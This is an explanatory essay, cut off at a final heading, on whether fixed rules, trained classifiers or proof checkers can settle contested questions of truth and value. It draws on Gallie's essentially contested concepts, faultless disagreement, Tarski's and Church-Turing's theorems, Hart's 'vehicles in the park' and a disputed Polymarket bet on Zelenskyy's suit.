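# Can Fixed Rules or Trained Classifiers Tell True from False, and Good from Bad, in Contested Cases?

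## Telling true from false and good from bad: what makes a case contested

Courts, editors, referees and content moderators spend much of their time judging whether claims are true or acts are acceptable, and they often disagree. A discriminator is any procedure, written or learned, that takes a claim or an act and returns a verdict such as true or false, good or bad. A spam filter is a modest example. People hope most for more ambitious ones in contested cases, where competent, informed people still give different verdicts.

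### Verdicts, labels and scores

An answer key, which engineers also call ground truth, is the set of correct verdicts that someone could use to score a discriminator. For a multiplication test, it is the list of products. A label is a verdict that somebody has attached to an example, such as "spam" on an e-mail. People mislabel things, so a set of labels may not be a correct answer key, though people often have to use it as one.

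Supervised learning fits a program, called a classifier, to labelled examples so that it reproduces the labels and extends them to new examples. For instance, a classifier trained on 10,000 e-mails marked "spam" or "not spam" will label the next one. An unsupervised method gets no labels. Given the same e-mails without the marks, it might sort them into two groups, but those could be English and French rather than spam and not spam. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions. Asked whether 391 is prime, a good one answers that it isn't, because 391 is 17 times 23.

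A spam filter produces a false positive when it discards a genuine letter from a bank, and a false negative when it lets through an advertisement for miracle pills. Many discriminators return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an e-mail counts as spam. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a discriminator scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two spam e-mails score 0.9 and 0.6, and two legitimate ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The spam e-mail scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of spam and legitimate e-mails, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

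The truth of a claim is different from a verdict on it. The number 391 was divisible by 17 before anyone tried the division, and it still would be if every mathematician called it prime. Whether the wrongness of an act is equally independent of people's verdicts is a harder question, and philosophers disagree about it.

Overall accuracy can also hide how a filter performs on contested cases. Suppose a filter judges 1,000 posts, 900 of them clear and 100 contested. If it gets 99% of the clear ones right and does no better than chance on the rest, it gets 891 plus 50 right, or 94.1% overall. That sounds good, but the filter is no help in settling arguments. Even the 50 is uncertain, because counting the right verdicts on contested posts requires already knowing the right answers. This raises what philosophers call the problem of the criterion, which is how to check a method of judging without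 already trusting another one.

### Five reasons why people keep disagreeing

Some cases are contested because evidence is missing. Two historians may disagree for decades about who wrote an unsigned letter. Somebody wrote it, so there is a correct answer, and finding a signed draft would settle the question.

A vague term produces a dispute that more evidence can't settle. Two people can count every hair on a man's head and still disagree about whether he is bald. They could agree on a cut-off number, but that would be a decision about how to use the word, and someone who needs the word for a different purpose could reasonably reject it.

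In other cases, the parties agree on the facts and on what the words mean but weigh the values at stake differently. For example, they may agree that a new road would save each driver twenty minutes and destroy a wood, but disagree about which matters more.

Some cases are contested because many judges make the same mistake. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times in three. When a magazine column explained this in 1990, many readers, including mathematicians, wrote in to insist that swapping made no difference. Errors that judges make independently tend to cancel when their verdicts are pooled, but shared errors do not, so a vote among those letter-writers would have given the wrong answer by a wide margin. An independent check, meaning evidence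 that does not come from the judges themselves, can settle the puzzle. Playing the game repeatedly with three playing cards is enough.

Finally, there may be no fact to be right about. If one person finds sardines delicious and another finds them disgusting, perhaps neither is wrong.

A single dispute can have several of these sources, and the parties often disagree about which ones apply. Someone who believes the other side lacks evidence will keep sending it articles, which will not help if the conflict is really over values.

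### Essentially contested concepts

W. B. Gallie's philosophy paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) presents an idea that involves both values and vague words. It begins with two remarks about a painting. Someone may challenge "this picture is painted in oils" by arguing that the paint is tempera. Both sides mean the same thing by the words and disagree only about the paint. A challenge to "this picture is a work of art" is usually about what "work of art" ought to mean.

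Gallie's example is an invented sport, something like skittles. It has no points or umpires, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. Each has loyal supporters, who call their own team the champions and try to win over the undecided. All the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired model, so they really are competing for one title, but no principle determines which of them has carried that model forward best.

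Gallie drew his conditions from this. Applying the concept must credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders of importance, and it must be open to change in ways that nobody can predict. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word, and have some grasp of the criteria those others use. Parties who meet these conditions might still be confused and using one word for several different things, so Gallie added two more. The rival uses must descend from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, and it must be plausible that the continuing competition keeps the achievement alive or improves it.

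Democracy was one of his examples. For some people it means above all that a majority can choose and remove governments, for others that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching political leadership, and for others that citizens take a continuous part in political life. He argued that these rival uses differ from competing scientific hypotheses because scientists have acknowledged methods for choosing between hypotheses, while a contested concept never suffers "a definite or judicial knock-out".

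Gallie thought these arguments could have real force without being able to end the dispute. For example, a brilliant display by a rival team may give a wavering supporter good reason to change sides, but only impress people with firmer loyalties. This is a problem for anyone who wants a discriminator, because a discriminator has to choose a side.

Gallie also applied the point to "good". He noted that moralists commonly hold that the word has a fundamental use on which rational people with the same facts will never differ, and that they cite saintly characters and acts of self-sacrifice. He accepted that everyone agrees on some appraisals. But someone may agree that a man was faithful, sober and hard-working and still have reservations about calling him a good husband.

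Gallie's theory is weakest in its last two conditions, which are meant to distinguish a genuine contest from mere confusion. He admitted that art has several traditions rather than a single exemplar, and he left open whether the struggle over "democracy" develops the democratic tradition or only inflames the conflicts around it. He called this part of his defence "conditional in the extreme". Even so, his sporting example makes it easy to see how a dispute could be both rational and endless.

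### Faultless disagreement

Gallie's supporters all think the others are wrong, but a more radical possibility is that nobody is. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless when one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that he is not. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and for either of them, changing her mind might be a change for the worse.

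Kölbel then gave a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way. The argument does not depend on the subject being painting, so no disagreement is faultless.

A realist accepts the proof and concludes that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a distinction people make all the time. When two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, they assume somebody miscounted, and they count again. They don't do this when they disagree about sardines. A milder realist adds that both women judged impeccably, though one still ended up with a false belief. This doesn't explain how an impeccable method could produce a false belief.

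Another way out is to deny that they disagree, on the ground that each is only reporting her own preference. Kölbel objected by pointing to cases where someone changes his mind. Someone who prefers Matisse on Monday, then looks harder and changes his mind by Wednesday, will say that his Monday belief about Matisse was false. But it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. His belief about Matisse and his belief about his own preference were therefore different beliefs, and the proposal treats them as one.

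Kölbel's own solution was to change the premise about mistakes, so that a person errs by believing what is not true from that person's own perspective. A perspective assigns truth or falsity to each proposition, and all perspectives must agree about chairs but may differ about sardines. This preserves the intuition that people can disagree without either being mistaken, but it makes truth itself relative, which many philosophers will not accept. According to the philosopher Crispin Wright, most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, with relativists as one exception.

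How far the idea extends into ethics is uncertain. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement* (2021), Wright applied it mainly to food, comedy, manners and aesthetics, and to ethics only for some people. Wright has also pointed to work by the moral psychologists Goodwin and Darley as evidence that ordinary people tend to treat moral questions as objective, and to studies cited by Jeremy Wyatt that find a similar tendency even for taste. Ordinary people could be wrong about this, but the findings weaken any argument that starts from the claim that everyone already knows morality is a matter of taste.

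According to Cohnitz and Marques in *Disagreements*, philosophers have concluded that where disagreements on a subject are faultless, the subject has no objective truths. There would then be no single answer key for scoring a discriminator, only one for each perspective. Some verdicts would still be better than others. Kölbel, for example, imagined a man who ranks two film stars by their looks but has forgotten what one of them looked like. The man is mistaken by his own standards, and would correct his ranking if he saw a photograph.

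### Four cases

"391 is a prime number" is false, and it is hardly contested. The number is odd, its digits do not add up to a multiple of three, and it does not end in five, so a roomful of people answering quickly might well all think it is prime. Dividing it by 17 shows that it is not. Arithmetic also has questions that the available evidence does not settle. In 2001, Wright used Goldbach's conjecture, then unproved, as a standard example of a question on which people did not know what to say or how to find out.

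The claim that the virus that causes COVID-19 reached people from an animal, without a laboratory accident, is either true or false, but it is contested mainly because evidence is missing. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) announced that a panel of 27 experts had concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals. China had not given the panel hundreds of early genetic sequences, fuller details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. In *COVID's origins* (2026), Venter and 22 other members of the original panel repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin and that certainty will require more data.

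People can also disagree about the evidence they do have. In January 2025 the CIA favored a laboratory origin for COVID-19, with low confidence and, as Fortune (2025) reported, without new intelligence. According to a memorandum from that month, described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the FBI and the Department of Energy also favored a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural one. In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had attributed such differences largely to how agencies weigh intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. Virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than the agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Anyone building an answer key would have to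 decide whose disagreement makes a case contested.

"This post is hateful" is a different sort of problem. If the post repeats an ethnic slur, the writer may be quoting it to condemn it, or may belong to the group and be joking with friends, and a moderator who sees only one line of text lacks the evidence to tell. Even when the moderator can read the whole conversation, the word "hateful" is still vague, because there is no agreed point at which mockery becomes hatred. The disagreement over that point reflects a conflict of values, since a person who cares most about the target of the post will draw the line in a different place from a person who cares most about free expression. This conflict makes "hateful" similar to Gallie's concepts, although his were words of praise and "hateful" condemns.

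The last case is a lie told to spare someone pain. A man asks a doctor whether his wife suffered before she died. She did, but the doctor tells him she did not. Everyone who knows the facts agrees that the doctor's statement is false, but they disagree about whether making it was wrong. Some of the disagreement comes from missing evidence, since nobody can be sure whether the man will find out or whether he would rather have known. Most of it comes from weighing honesty against mercy. If two thoughtful people still disagreed after learning every fact, a realist would hold that one of them had made a moral mistake, perhaps one that a whole society shares, while a relativist might hold that neither had. Of the four cases, this is the one where it is least clear that the disputed question has a correct answer.

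People have proposed three ways to decide cases like these. A rule sets out its conditions in advance, in words or code. Examples are an instruction to try every possible divisor of a number and a ban on posts that call for violence against an ethnic group. A classifier trained on labels learns a standard from human verdicts, such as thousands of posts that moderators have marked as hateful or harmless, and applies it to posts that no moderator has seen. Label-free methods use neither an answer key nor labelled examples. Some estimate the truth from the pattern of agreement among several judges, and others search inside a language model for something that behaves as truth should, in that it never marks both a statement and its denial as true.

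## Truths that a fixed procedure can check

In 1666 the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote a doctoral thesis in law on ambiguous cases. He later hoped that people could settle all kinds of disputes by calculation. He imagined a universal language with a symbol for each simple concept, and a method of reasoning that would work on sentences as arithmetic works on numbers. Two philosophers who disagreed could then sit down and say "let us calculate". Leibniz wanted this to work for morals and metaphysics as well as for mathematics.

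The hope that a fixed procedure can settle disputes is reasonable. People who distrust each other can still agree that 17 times 23 is 391, because each can work it out alone. If one gets 381, they can compare their working line by line until they find the mistake. Neither has to accept the other's judgement or find a judge they both respect.

### Decision procedures

Logicians have since built parts of what Leibniz wanted. A decision procedure is a fixed method that correctly answers any yes-or-no question of a certain kind in a finite number of steps. Dividing a whole number by 17 and checking for a remainder is a decision procedure for whether it is a multiple of 17.

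Truth tables do the same for simple arguments. Suppose two historians disagree about whether Byron, who died in 1824, wrote an unsigned letter. They accept that if he wrote it, the paper dates from 1824 or earlier. The first historian argues that the paper does date from then, so Byron wrote the letter. The second argues that the paper is later, so he did not. Let B stand for "Byron wrote the letter" and P for "the paper dates from 1824 or earlier". Logicians count "if B then P" as false only when B is true and P is false. Each argument then becomes one formula:

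- First historian: if (if B then P) and P, then B.
- Second historian: if (if B then P) and not P, then not B.

An argument in propositional logic is valid if its formula is true in every row of its truth table, whatever the facts are.

| B | P | if B then P | First historian's formula | Second historian's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
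| false | true | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The first argument fails in the third row, where the paper is old enough but somebody else wrote on it. The second argument is valid. Anyone who fills in the table will get these results, even someone who has never heard of Byron. But the table can't show who wrote the letter, because that depends on the age of the paper.

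Each extra letter in a formula doubles the number of rows in its truth table. Thirty letters need more than a billion rows, and 300 need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods avoid much of this work. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found a faster algorithm for 3SAT, the problem of whether any row makes a formula of a certain standard shape true. For a formula with n letters, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). That is still very fast growth, but the result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that implied no algorithm could do so well.

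Some richer subjects have decision procedures too. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found one for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Alfred Tarski found one for the algebra of the real numbers, which covers much of school geometry. A computer can therefore settle whether the three medians of every triangle meet at a point by following Tarski's procedure.

### Checking a proof and finding one

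Most of mathematics has no decision procedure, and mathematicians rely on proofs. A formal proof is a list of lines. Each line must be an axiom (a sentence everyone has agreed to start from) or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule says that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A clerk can check each line against the axioms and rules without knowing what the symbols mean, and the check ends after the last line.

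Finding a proof is different, because nobody knows in advance how long it will be. The clerk could write out every possible list of lines in order of length and check each one. If the sentence has a proof, the clerk will eventually reach it. If it has none, the clerk will go on forever without learning that no proof exists.

Lean, a program known as a proof assistant, checks proofs by a fixed procedure. Because a small core of the program checks every step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. This matters more now that AI systems write many proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from a model that had tried about 4,000 open problems. According to Aaronson, the model solved about one problem in ten, using an average of some three hours of heavy computing for each one solved. Its failure to solve the others does not show that those conjectures are false.

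Some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates, and almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the evening of the release, she found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it. By the end of the month, she had studied the proof closely with colleagues and was giving talks on it. Lean had already checked the proof, and that check did not depend on anyone understanding it.

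Experts have begun to rely on machine-checked proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen discusses OpenAI's full solution to a problem he had partly solved in 2016. He presumed the solution was correct before he had looked at it, partly because he had heard of a Lean formalisation. This is fairly reasonable for a proof that a machine has checked line by line, though it would be rash for a colleague's unread manuscript.

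### Church and Turing's theorem

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a decision procedure for first-order logic, which adds the words "every" and "some" to the logic of truth tables. A sentence with those words can be about infinitely many things, so no finite table covers all the cases. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such decision procedure exists.

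To define a procedure exactly, Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and follows a finite list of instructions. Such a machine can run any ordinary computer program, and nobody has found a step-by-step method that it cannot carry out.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, that takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

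If D stops when given its own text, H must have answered "runs forever", which is wrong. If D runs forever, H must have answered "stops", which is also wrong. So no program can do what H was supposed to do.

The result carries over to logic because, for any program and input, one can write a first-order sentence that describes them, concludes that the program stops, and is valid exactly when it does. A procedure that could decide whether any first-order sentence is valid would therefore do the job of H, which is impossible.

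### Tarski's theorem

Church and Turing's theorem is about whether a sentence is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Tarski's 1933 theorem is about whether a sentence of arithmetic is simply true, and it rules out more than programs. The language of arithmetic has symbols for whole numbers, addition, multiplication and equality, and for logical words such as "not" and "every".

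A formula in this language can pick out a set of numbers. For example, "x is greater than 1, and whenever y times z equals x, either y or z is 1" picks out the primes, so 17 satisfies it and 391 doesn't. Tarski asked whether some formula could pick out the truths.

Formulas apply to numbers, so each sentence first needs a code number. Any fixed scheme works, such as replacing every symbol with digits and joining the digits. Suppose there is a formula True(x) that the code numbers of true sentences satisfy and no other numbers do.

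The next step is to build a sentence that denies its own truth. Formulas with a blank, such as "x is prime", also have code numbers. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code number n and filling its blank with the number n itself. If "x is prime" had the code number 391, then d(391) would be the code number of "391 is prime". Working out d(n) is mechanical, and the language of arithmetic can express any mechanical calculation.

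So the language also has the formula "d(x) does not satisfy True". This formula has a blank, x, and a code number, b. Filling the blank with b gives the sentence "d(b) does not satisfy True", which we can call L.

By definition, d(b) is the code number of the sentence formed by filling the blank in formula b with b. That sentence is L, so L amounts to "the code number of L does not satisfy True", or more simply "L is not true".

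Tarski assumed that arithmetic has a formula True(x) satisfied by exactly the code numbers of its true sentences. Arithmetic also has a sentence L that is true exactly when L's own code number does not satisfy True(x). Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false. If L is true, its code number satisfies True(x), so L is false. If L is false, its code number does not satisfy True(x), so L is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, and Tarski's only assumption was that True(x) exists, so there is no such formula.

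This also rules out a program that sorts all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false. If there were such a program, a formula could describe its calculations, and that formula would be True(x). A classifier trained on examples is also a program, so the same limit applies to it.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is closely related. Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is a formula that expresses "x has a proof from these axioms". No formula picks out the truths, so the provable statements can't be the same as the true ones. If the axioms are all true, everything provable from them is also true, so some truths must have no proof from them.

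Tarski showed how to define truth for arithmetic in a richer language. But that richer language cannot define truth for itself either.

### What the theorems do not show

The theorems don't support the conclusion that, because no rule can capture truth, people must use judgement in cases that rules can't decide.

The theorems concern every sentence of a language at once. For any single sentence of arithmetic, either a program that always prints "true" or one that always prints "false" gives the right answer. Perhaps nobody knows which, but the theorems give no reason to think that ignorance is permanent.

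The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute BB(n) for every n. Yet in 2024 an online collaboration proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and a computer checked the proof.

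For larger n, a particular set of axioms may not be able to settle the question. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot settle the value of BB(8000). Jeffrey Ketchersid later used Claude agents to lower the number to 335, and Aaronson reported in October 2026 that Elliot Glazer had then lowered it to 230. These results assume that ZFC is consistent. A mathematician could add a stronger axiom that settles more values, but would then need a reason to believe it, and a proof checker can't provide one.

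The theorems don't show that human judges do better either. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that they do, because for any consistent machine that proves arithmetical sentences, a person can construct a sentence that the machine can't prove and see that it is true. The usual reply is that the person can see this only by already knowing that the machine is consistent. The machine itself can often prove that the sentence is true if its own axioms are consistent. People have no special ability to see whether a long, unfamiliar list of axioms contains a contradiction. We have no reason to think that a person or a committee could correctly sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false.

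Very few disputes outside mathematics depend on sentences like L. The more practical difficulty for Leibniz's plan is translating a dispute into symbols.

### The formalisation gap

A proof checker checks a formal statement, but people usually care about an informal claim, and a person has to judge whether the two match. The possible mismatch is called the formalisation gap. A conjecture about quantum computers shows that this gap can be large even in a favourable case.

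Some quantum algorithms, such as Shor's, need to read exponentially less of their input than any ordinary algorithm would. They do this on inputs that conceal a pattern, such as a repeating sequence. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was meant to explain why nobody had found such an advantage on random inputs. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, stated it in terms of a polynomial p of degree d, whose value is between 0 and 1 for every string of n bits. He used two quantities:

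- Var(p), the average difference between the values of p at two random strings.
- The influence of a bit, which is the average change in p when that bit flips.

The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed polynomial in Var(p)/d.

An earlier theorem shows that if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary algorithm can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the conjecture is true, the number of steps this takes is polynomial in T for most inputs.

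In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof. Aaronson worked through all of it, taking some standard facts on faith, and thought it was great. Another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas, and Keller and Klein retracted the paper. Even a careful expert can miss a bad step, which is a strong argument for having a machine check each one.

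In November 2026 Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a physics start-up, announced a proof of a conjecture published by Aaronson and Ambainis. Its research system, running an Anthropic model that was not yet public, had found the proof by the third day of a run. Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions, and two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) also reported that, according to PSI's documentation, a human reader has to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the published conjecture, and that one of the theorems depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised.

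Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one takes some care. "At least a fixed polynomial in Var(p)/d" means, roughly, that a single exponent c works for every p, so that some bit always has an influence of at least (Var(p)/d)^c. Someone writing this in Lean might reverse the order of the quantifiers and claim only that for every p there is some exponent that works. That claim is trivial, because if p varies at all, at least one bit has some influence, and since Var(p)/d is less than 1, a large enough exponent makes (Var(p)/d)^c smaller than that influence. Lean would accept a short proof and issue a valid certificate, but the result would be of no use to anyone interested in quantum computers.

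Other differences are harmless, but recognizing this takes mathematical knowledge. Aaronson's Var(p) averages absolute differences, whereas the usual variance averages squared ones. Since p is always between 0 and 1, each quantity is bounded by a polynomial in the other, so the change doesn't affect whether the conjecture is true. Even the people who pose a problem can misstate it. Aaronson's 2019 post first stated the conjecture for strings of two bits instead of n, until a reader pointed out the mistake in the comments.

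Experts also read the new proof. According to Infobae, four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August called it an enormous result. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reported that Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, and that he noted leading researchers had explained it. AI models had written both the proof and its formal statement, and Lean could not check whether that statement expressed the intended theorem, so people had to. The formal check still made their task much smaller, because a reader who trusts Lean only has to judge a few definitions and the final statement, not the thousands of steps in between.

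Outside mathematics, disputes are usually about the definitions. To compute the probability that the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal, someone must first assign a numerical weight to each piece of evidence, and the US intelligence agencies disagreed about how to weigh the evidence. To turn "this post is hateful" into a formula, someone has to define the vague word "hateful" precisely.

Moral disputes are similar. Suppose a doctor lies to a grieving husband by telling him that his wife did not suffer. One person starts from the premise that lying to a patient's family is always wrong, and derives that the doctor acted wrongly. Another starts from the premises that a lie is permissible when it spares someone great pain and harms nobody, and that this lie did so, and derives that the doctor did nothing wrong. Lean would accept both derivations, and the two people would still disagree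 about which premise to accept.

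## Written rules and the cases they do not settle

Most of the rules people live by are stated in ordinary words rather than symbols, and no program can check whether someone has applied them correctly. People still apply them all day without trouble, except in cases that the people who wrote them did not consider.

### Vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", or people could not use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others.

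Logic can't settle these cases. If bicycles are vehicles, a rule against vehicles in the park bans them, but whether they are vehicles is the point in dispute. Hart thought somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. A judge can hide the decision, for instance by defining a vehicle by the features of a typical car, which runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. An electric toy car then counts as a vehicle and a bicycle doesn't, though the judge hasn't considered how either would affect the park.

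In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague because people already hesitate over whether some men are bald. But a word can be clear in every case anyone has met and still be unclear in a case nobody imagined. Waismann's example was a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. A park authority can reduce vagueness by defining "vehicle", but it can't list everything that somebody will later invent.

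The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong about the easy cases too. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is as good an example of a vehicle as any car, yet the rule was surely not meant to prevent war memorials. According to Fuller, ordinary cars are easy cases because a noisy car defeats the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or safety, and not because of the meaning of "vehicle" alone.

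Fuller's other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning is sitting upright, snoring gently. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, and a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller suggested that a judge could let him go, fine the other man, and still be faithful to the law.

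The examples are a good argument against reading a rule one word at a time, but a weaker argument that its purpose settles the matter. Some citizens in Fuller's imaginary town consider the truck an eyesore, and they could claim that the rule was meant to keep machinery out of the park. A defender of Hart can also say that the rule bans the truck and that the council should make an exception for it. This keeps the rule predictable. If the man with the blanket were punished because of the rule's purpose, he could reasonably complain that he had checked the rule and had not slept.

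### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Polymarket is a website where people bet on yes-or-no questions. In 2025, one question was whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Under the site's rules, as copied in Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the answer would be "Yes" if he was photographed or filmed wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30. The images had to be authentic and published within the same dates. The rules said that the "resolution source will be a consensus of credible reporting", but they did not define "suit".

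On June 24 Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and black trousers, with no tie. Most media reports called it a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Some bettors thought that settled the question, because the rules made the press the source for the answer. Others pointed to the unusual cut of the jacket and the missing tie. They also had a precedent from May, when voters refused to count a similar outfit under Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before June?*, a question with the same wording apart from its dates. The chief fashion critic of the New York Times, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, described the clothes as an attempt to combine the look of a suit with that of the battlefield, such as patch pockets and a high neckline.

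Fuller's approach leads to an argument from the question's apparent purpose. In February a reporter at the White House had asked Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he had answered that he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* therefore describes the question as essentially a bet on peace. On that reading, a dark jacket at a wartime summit was irrelevant. But the Ukrainian word he used, *kostyum*, can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit, and the written question does not mention the war. Ordinary usage and the press favoured "Yes", while the apparent purpose and the precedent favoured "No".

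Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote in secret. Those who hold more tokens get more votes, and UMA fines those who vote with the minority. The Zelenskyy question went through three rounds. "Yes" never received more than 7.26% of the vote, and on July 8 the question resolved to "No", after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The size of the majority is weak evidence about the jacket, because voters who expect a fine for being in the minority have a reason to vote as others will, and everyone could predict the outcome from the May decision.

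In nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter also had a stake in the bet, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The same article contains the best argument for written rules, a Polymarket spokeswoman's figure that only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote.

Better drafting might not remove the rest. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 questions that had led to disputes and 549 that had not, and asked the models to tell them apart. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from how events unfold. Perhaps the models were bad at spotting loose wording, as no human drafters took the same test for comparison. Still, Waismann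 would have predicted this result. In June 2026, bettors were fighting over whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied even the seemingly clear word "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

### Rules for applying rules

"A consensus of credible reporting" was a rule for applying the rule about suits, but it soon needed interpretation too, because it did not settle whether a headline counts as reporting or whether most outlets make a consensus. In a passage quoted by *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Hart wrote that canons of interpretation, the rules lawyers use for reading other rules, cannot "provide for their own interpretation" because they also consist of general words.

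Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. Told to do the same as before, he replies that he is doing the same. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may interpret each new explanation just as oddly.

Saul Kripke drew a sceptical argument about rules from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now add 68 and 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in every other case, so you should answer 5. Your past sums fit both functions. You might reply that you were following a further rule, such as counting two heaps together,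 but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting". Your disposition to answer 125 does not settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and for very large numbers they have no disposition to answer at all.

If the sceptic's argument works, no rule determines its own application. But this can't explain why only some cases are contested, because the same doubt applies equally to 68 plus 57, where everyone agrees, and to Zelenskyy's jacket, where they don't.

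Wittgenstein thought the regress rested on a misunderstanding. It begins only if grasping a rule always means interpreting it, and he held that people also grasp rules by following them in practice. Children learn to add by doing sums until they carry on as everyone else does. Kripke took this to mean that 125 is correct because the community of people who add would accept it. Critics answered that, on this view, a whole community could never be wrong about a sum.

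Shared training seems to be what makes written rules usable. Traders and fashion critics have enough training in common to agree about a pinstriped three-piece, but not about a field jacket with suit trousers. Adding text to a rule moves the disagreement to the new text, though it may also reduce it. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) reports that an AI auditor examined the same 37,286 moderation cases from r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum, with three versions of the forum's rules. It rated 18.2% of the decisions ambiguous when it saw only the rules' titles, 8.8% with descriptions added, and 7.4% with the full text. So a few sentences of explanation removed about half of the ambiguity, and the remaining text removed much less. These are one model's ratings, and human moderators might find different cases ambiguous.

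### Deciding before or after

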